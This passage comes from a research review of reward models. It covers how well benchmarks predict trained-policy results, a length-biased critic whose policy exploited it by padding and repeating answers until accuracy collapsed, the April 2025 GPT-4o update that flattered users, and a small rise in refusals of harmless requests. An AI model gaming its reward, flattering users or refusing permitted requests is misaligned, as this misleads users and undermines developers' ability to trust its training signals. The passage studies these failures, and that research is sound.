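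RewardBench 2 identified the very poor reward models. Among the nine good ones that matched the policy, however, benchmark scores varied by almost 19 points, while results after PPO varied by 1.2 points. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores also made the best best-of-16 choices, but the policies trained against them improved by at most 2.3 points. These three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from Tulu. Without the deliberately poor models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is about −0.7.

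RM-Bench accuracy was no better a guide to policy performance. Of these 14 reward models, the one with the highest RM-Bench accuracy (71.2%) produced a policy that scored 55.8, while the one with the lowest (65.9%) produced the best policy, which scored 60.7. The experiment varied base models, data and training settings rather than bias corrections, so it doesn't test whether a higher score on the Hard split leads to a better policy.

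Best-of-16 probably tracks the benchmark better because the two are similar. In best-of-16, the reward model ranks a few responses from an unchanged language model, and the KL divergence from that model can't exceed about 1.8. PPO updates the model, so the responses change. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work by Razin and colleagues, which found that training depends on how widely the reward model's scores vary across a policy's responses. Accuracy doesn't measure that variation.

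It is less clear why the base model matters so much. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity to style may partly explain the advantage of matched pairs. Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of the finished model. This is a problem for the editing methods, because removing a public reward model's sensitivity to length or Markdown doesn't change its base model.

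For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the PPO result from the best checkpoint across several training runs. A policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak, so the small differences among the nine matched reward models don't show that all nine are equally safe to optimise against.

### Results from other benchmarks

Benchmark scores can predict best-of-n results well when tasks have checkable answers. *ToolRM* (2025) tested 11 reward models on choosing correct calls to software tools. Scores on its benchmark had an average correlation of 0.84 with best-of-32 performance, ranging from 0.62 to 0.94 depending on which model wrote the candidates.

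How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train policies by group relative policy optimisation, an alternative to PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. A benchmark close to the policy's intended use seems to predict its performance better, although the benchmark's developers also chose the tests of policy performance.

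The relation is weaker for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results for its own benchmark, and of 0.14 or less for two alternative benchmarks. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models. If so, even the largest could easily be due to chance. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the relationship between accuracy and policy performance "poorly understood", which seems fair.

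In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two reward models that write an explanation before choosing a response. (RRM-32B is unrelated to the RRM method described earlier.) Their scores differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each model under the same settings. The reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

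They suggest that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason. In one illustration, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. The researchers had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched it. The table gives the share of correct choices whose explanation didn't match.

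| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on correct choices | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on choices and explanations | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% |

Training the judge on correct choices alone slightly raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, but it also increased the share of mismatched explanations. Lai and colleagues then rewarded the judge only when its choice was correct and its explanation matched the reference, and they report that this produced better policies. Gemini-3-Pro supplies the extra information about which features are spurious and also checks the explanations. A judge's written explanation may not be the real cause of its choice, and because the two judges differ in both size and training, comparing them can't establish why one policy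 collapsed.

### A length correction tested in training

The clearest test of how a policy responds to a stronger or weaker correction uses mathematics problems. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took their reward from a critic instead of a human-preference model. A critic is a network that PPO normally trains alongside the policy to predict, from an unfinished response, the reward the finished response will receive. They trained the critic on about 563,000 solutions, which an automatic answer checker had labelled 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, so the critic learned to estimate the probability of success. They then froze the critic and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on its scores, without the answer checker or a KL penalty.

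The critic had learned a bias against long solutions. Longer solutions were more often wrong, so they deserved somewhat lower scores on average. But the average score also fell with length among correct solutions, from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that finished within the token limit, and among incorrect ones, from 0.37 to 0.17. When the policy was trained on the raw scores in an early experiment, its solutions became 73% shorter within 100 steps and its accuracy fell by 17 points.

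### How the correction works

The correction subtracts an amount that depends on length:

corrected score = critic's score − b(length)

To find b, the researchers sort solutions into ten groups by length. For each group, they calculate the difference between the average score of its correct solutions and the average score of all correct solutions. They do the same for incorrect solutions, then average the two differences.

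Suppose that correct solutions average 0.80 overall and incorrect ones 0.30. If the shortest group averages 0.90 for correct solutions and 0.40 for incorrect ones, both are 0.10 above the overall averages, so the correction subtracts 0.10 from every short solution. If the longest group averages 0.65 and 0.20, these are 0.15 and 0.10 below the overall averages, so the correction adds their mean, 0.125, to every long solution. Treating correct and incorrect solutions separately preserves the gap between them, much as the conditional version of the CRM penalty does. The answer checker supplies the correctness labels this requires.

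One curve can't fit both classes if their scores fall at different rates. The scores above fall by 0.31 for correct solutions and 0.20 for incorrect ones, so a correction based on the average of about 0.255 would be too weak for correct solutions and too strong for incorrect ones. The correlations that Li and colleagues report fit this explanation. With the version of the correction they adopted, the correlation between score and length changed from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions and from −0.32 to +0.22 among incorrect ones. Shorter correct solutions still tended to score higher, but among incorrect solutions the longer ones now did.

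### Four strengths of correction

For the main comparison, the researchers fitted a new curve to finished solutions and applied different amounts of it in four runs. One run had no correction and another used the whole curve. In the other two, the correction followed the curve up to a certain length and stayed constant beyond it. The researchers measured the correction's strength as its spread among eight solutions to the same problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. They measured accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

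| Correction applied | Strength | Training steps | Change in length | Peak AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Up to 2,828 tokens | 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Up to 3,558 tokens | 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Whole curve | 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

With no correction, the policy wrote shorter solutions. As the correction became stronger, the solutions shortened less and then became longer instead. The policy started at 21.2% on AIME, and only the run with the smallest change in length finished above that, by less than one point. The runs differ in duration, each setting has only one run, and a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the overall pattern in length is much clearer.

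The fully corrected run produced both the best and the worst result. It peaked at 29.2%, compared with 25.0% for ordinary PPO with the answer checker, and its peak remains the highest after Li and colleagues adjust for choosing the best of many noisy evaluations. It then lost 13 points, and by the end 97% of its training solutions reached the limit of 5,120 tokens. If the new curve also left longer incorrect solutions with higher scores, that could explain the increase in length, but the researchers report the remaining correlations only for the version they adopted.

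Repeated answers were also a better sign of the damage than length. Across checkpoints, they had a correlation of −0.87 with accuracy on held-out problems, compared with −0.51 for length. In the fully corrected run, the average number of times a solution stated its answer rose from 1.8 to 68, and the share of solutions that never finished their reasoning section rose from 25% to 91%. The policy may have found another feature that the critic rewarded, as Lamparth and colleagues would predict, but restating an answer also makes a solution longer, so the experiment can't separate repetition from length.

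The decline appeared only on held-out questions. Comparing the reward with the truth on the training problems would not have revealed it, because the critic's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout. Accuracy on those problems was higher at the end than at the start.

### Removing the incentive to score higher

Li and colleagues avoided the drift by replacing the continuous reward with a yes-or-no decision:

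reward = 1 if the corrected score is above 0.52, and 0 otherwise

Once a solution passes the threshold, changing its length to gain a few more points has no benefit. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value, even though the correction's measured strength was 91%. Over the last ten evaluations, AIME accuracy averaged 22.1%, compared with 22.5% for ordinary PPO. The policy no longer reached 29%, but it didn't collapse.

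The threshold was not enough without the length correction. With a similar threshold and no correction, solutions became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about four points. Even with the full method, the share of solutions that received a reward had drifted about five points above the true success rate by step 300, so some wrong solutions were being rewarded.

This remedy doesn't transfer to a human-preference model in any obvious way. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and the critic's score approximates a probability that means the same thing for every problem. But Bradley–Terry training allows all the scores for a prompt to shift by the same constant, so a threshold that suits one prompt may be far too high or low for another. A developer could compare each response with a reference response to the same prompt, but would still have to decide how much better it must be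 to count as good enough.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, a similar problem reached users of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, within days of releasing it.

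The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and also mentions changes to memory and newer data, so the ratings were probably one cause among several.

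A simple calculation shows how adding a useful signal can reverse an incentive. Suppose the main signal takes one point from a flattering answer and the ratings add two. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, flattery costs 0.7 points. If they have 40%, it earns 0.2, although neither signal has changed. (These weights are invented, as OpenAI doesn't give the real ones.)

OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. The A/B tests used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward signal, so if users rate flattery highly, flattery will score well on both.

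The episode illustrates why labels alone are not enough, though it doesn't test any of the methods for correcting reward models. Agreement helped predict the ratings, so a method that keeps whatever predicts the label could have kept it. A penalty on named features would have required someone to name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but it added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process only after the rollback.

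### Comparisons by other groups

GRM, InfoRM and CausalRM have all produced better policies than standard reward models in PPO tests, but each method's developers ran the tests themselves. To rank the methods fairly, a group with no method of its own would need to tune each reward model equally and train policies against it. None of the work discussed here includes such a comparison.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* tests both GRM and ODIN. It reports the poor GRM results described earlier and finds that ODIN also fails in its setting. However, its researchers were promoting a rival method. They also object that nobody had yet shown that RRM reduces reward hacking during reinforcement learning.

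Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ODIN and the CRM penalty on the planted-phrase test. For the other two methods, they specified which phrase to ignore.

| Method | Knows the phrase | Accuracy, in-distribution | Accuracy, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| CRM penalty | Yes | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| InfoRM | No | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6% | 61.2% |

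ODIN and CRM were within 0.6 points of InfoRM in accuracy on pairs, although InfoRM had no information about the phrase. The comparison can't show whether naming the feature helps surprisingly little or these versions of ODIN and CRM needed more tuning. It also doesn't measure the policies' behaviour.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed what earlier papers had measured on the policies themselves. They compared published evidence and didn't run the methods against each other. Two of the reviewers, Lamparth and Fein, also developed the null-space projection method. They all note that ODIN's main comparison scores each policy against the starting model. ODIN's policy is compared directly only with a policy trained under a length penalty, not with one trained on an uncorrected reward model.

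CROME reports only two measurements of behaviour apart from task performance: average length and how often the selected responses refused harmless requests. The refusal rate was 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points higher than with the ordinary reward model at every number of candidates. That increase is small, but a test of the targeted bias would miss this kind of side effect.

### Larger models and use in practice

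The policies trained with GRM, ODIN, CRM, InfoRM, CausalRM and CROME had at most 9 billion parameters. Patterning reduced style bias in a 27-billion-parameter reward model, but that result was measured on benchmark pairs. Lai and colleagues used judges with 14 and 32 billion parameters and a policy with 8 billion. Their results suggest that a larger judge can still cause a collapse, but they didn't test any of these six methods.

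Developers do try to correct reward models, as the curated training data behind Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Allen Institute for AI's reward model shows. Some of CROME's researchers work at Google DeepMind, but their paper doesn't show that the company's products use the method. In the papers discussed here and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, no laboratory says it trained a released assistant with one of these methods. OpenAI describes its reward signals only in general terms, so the lack of such a statement is weak evidence either way.
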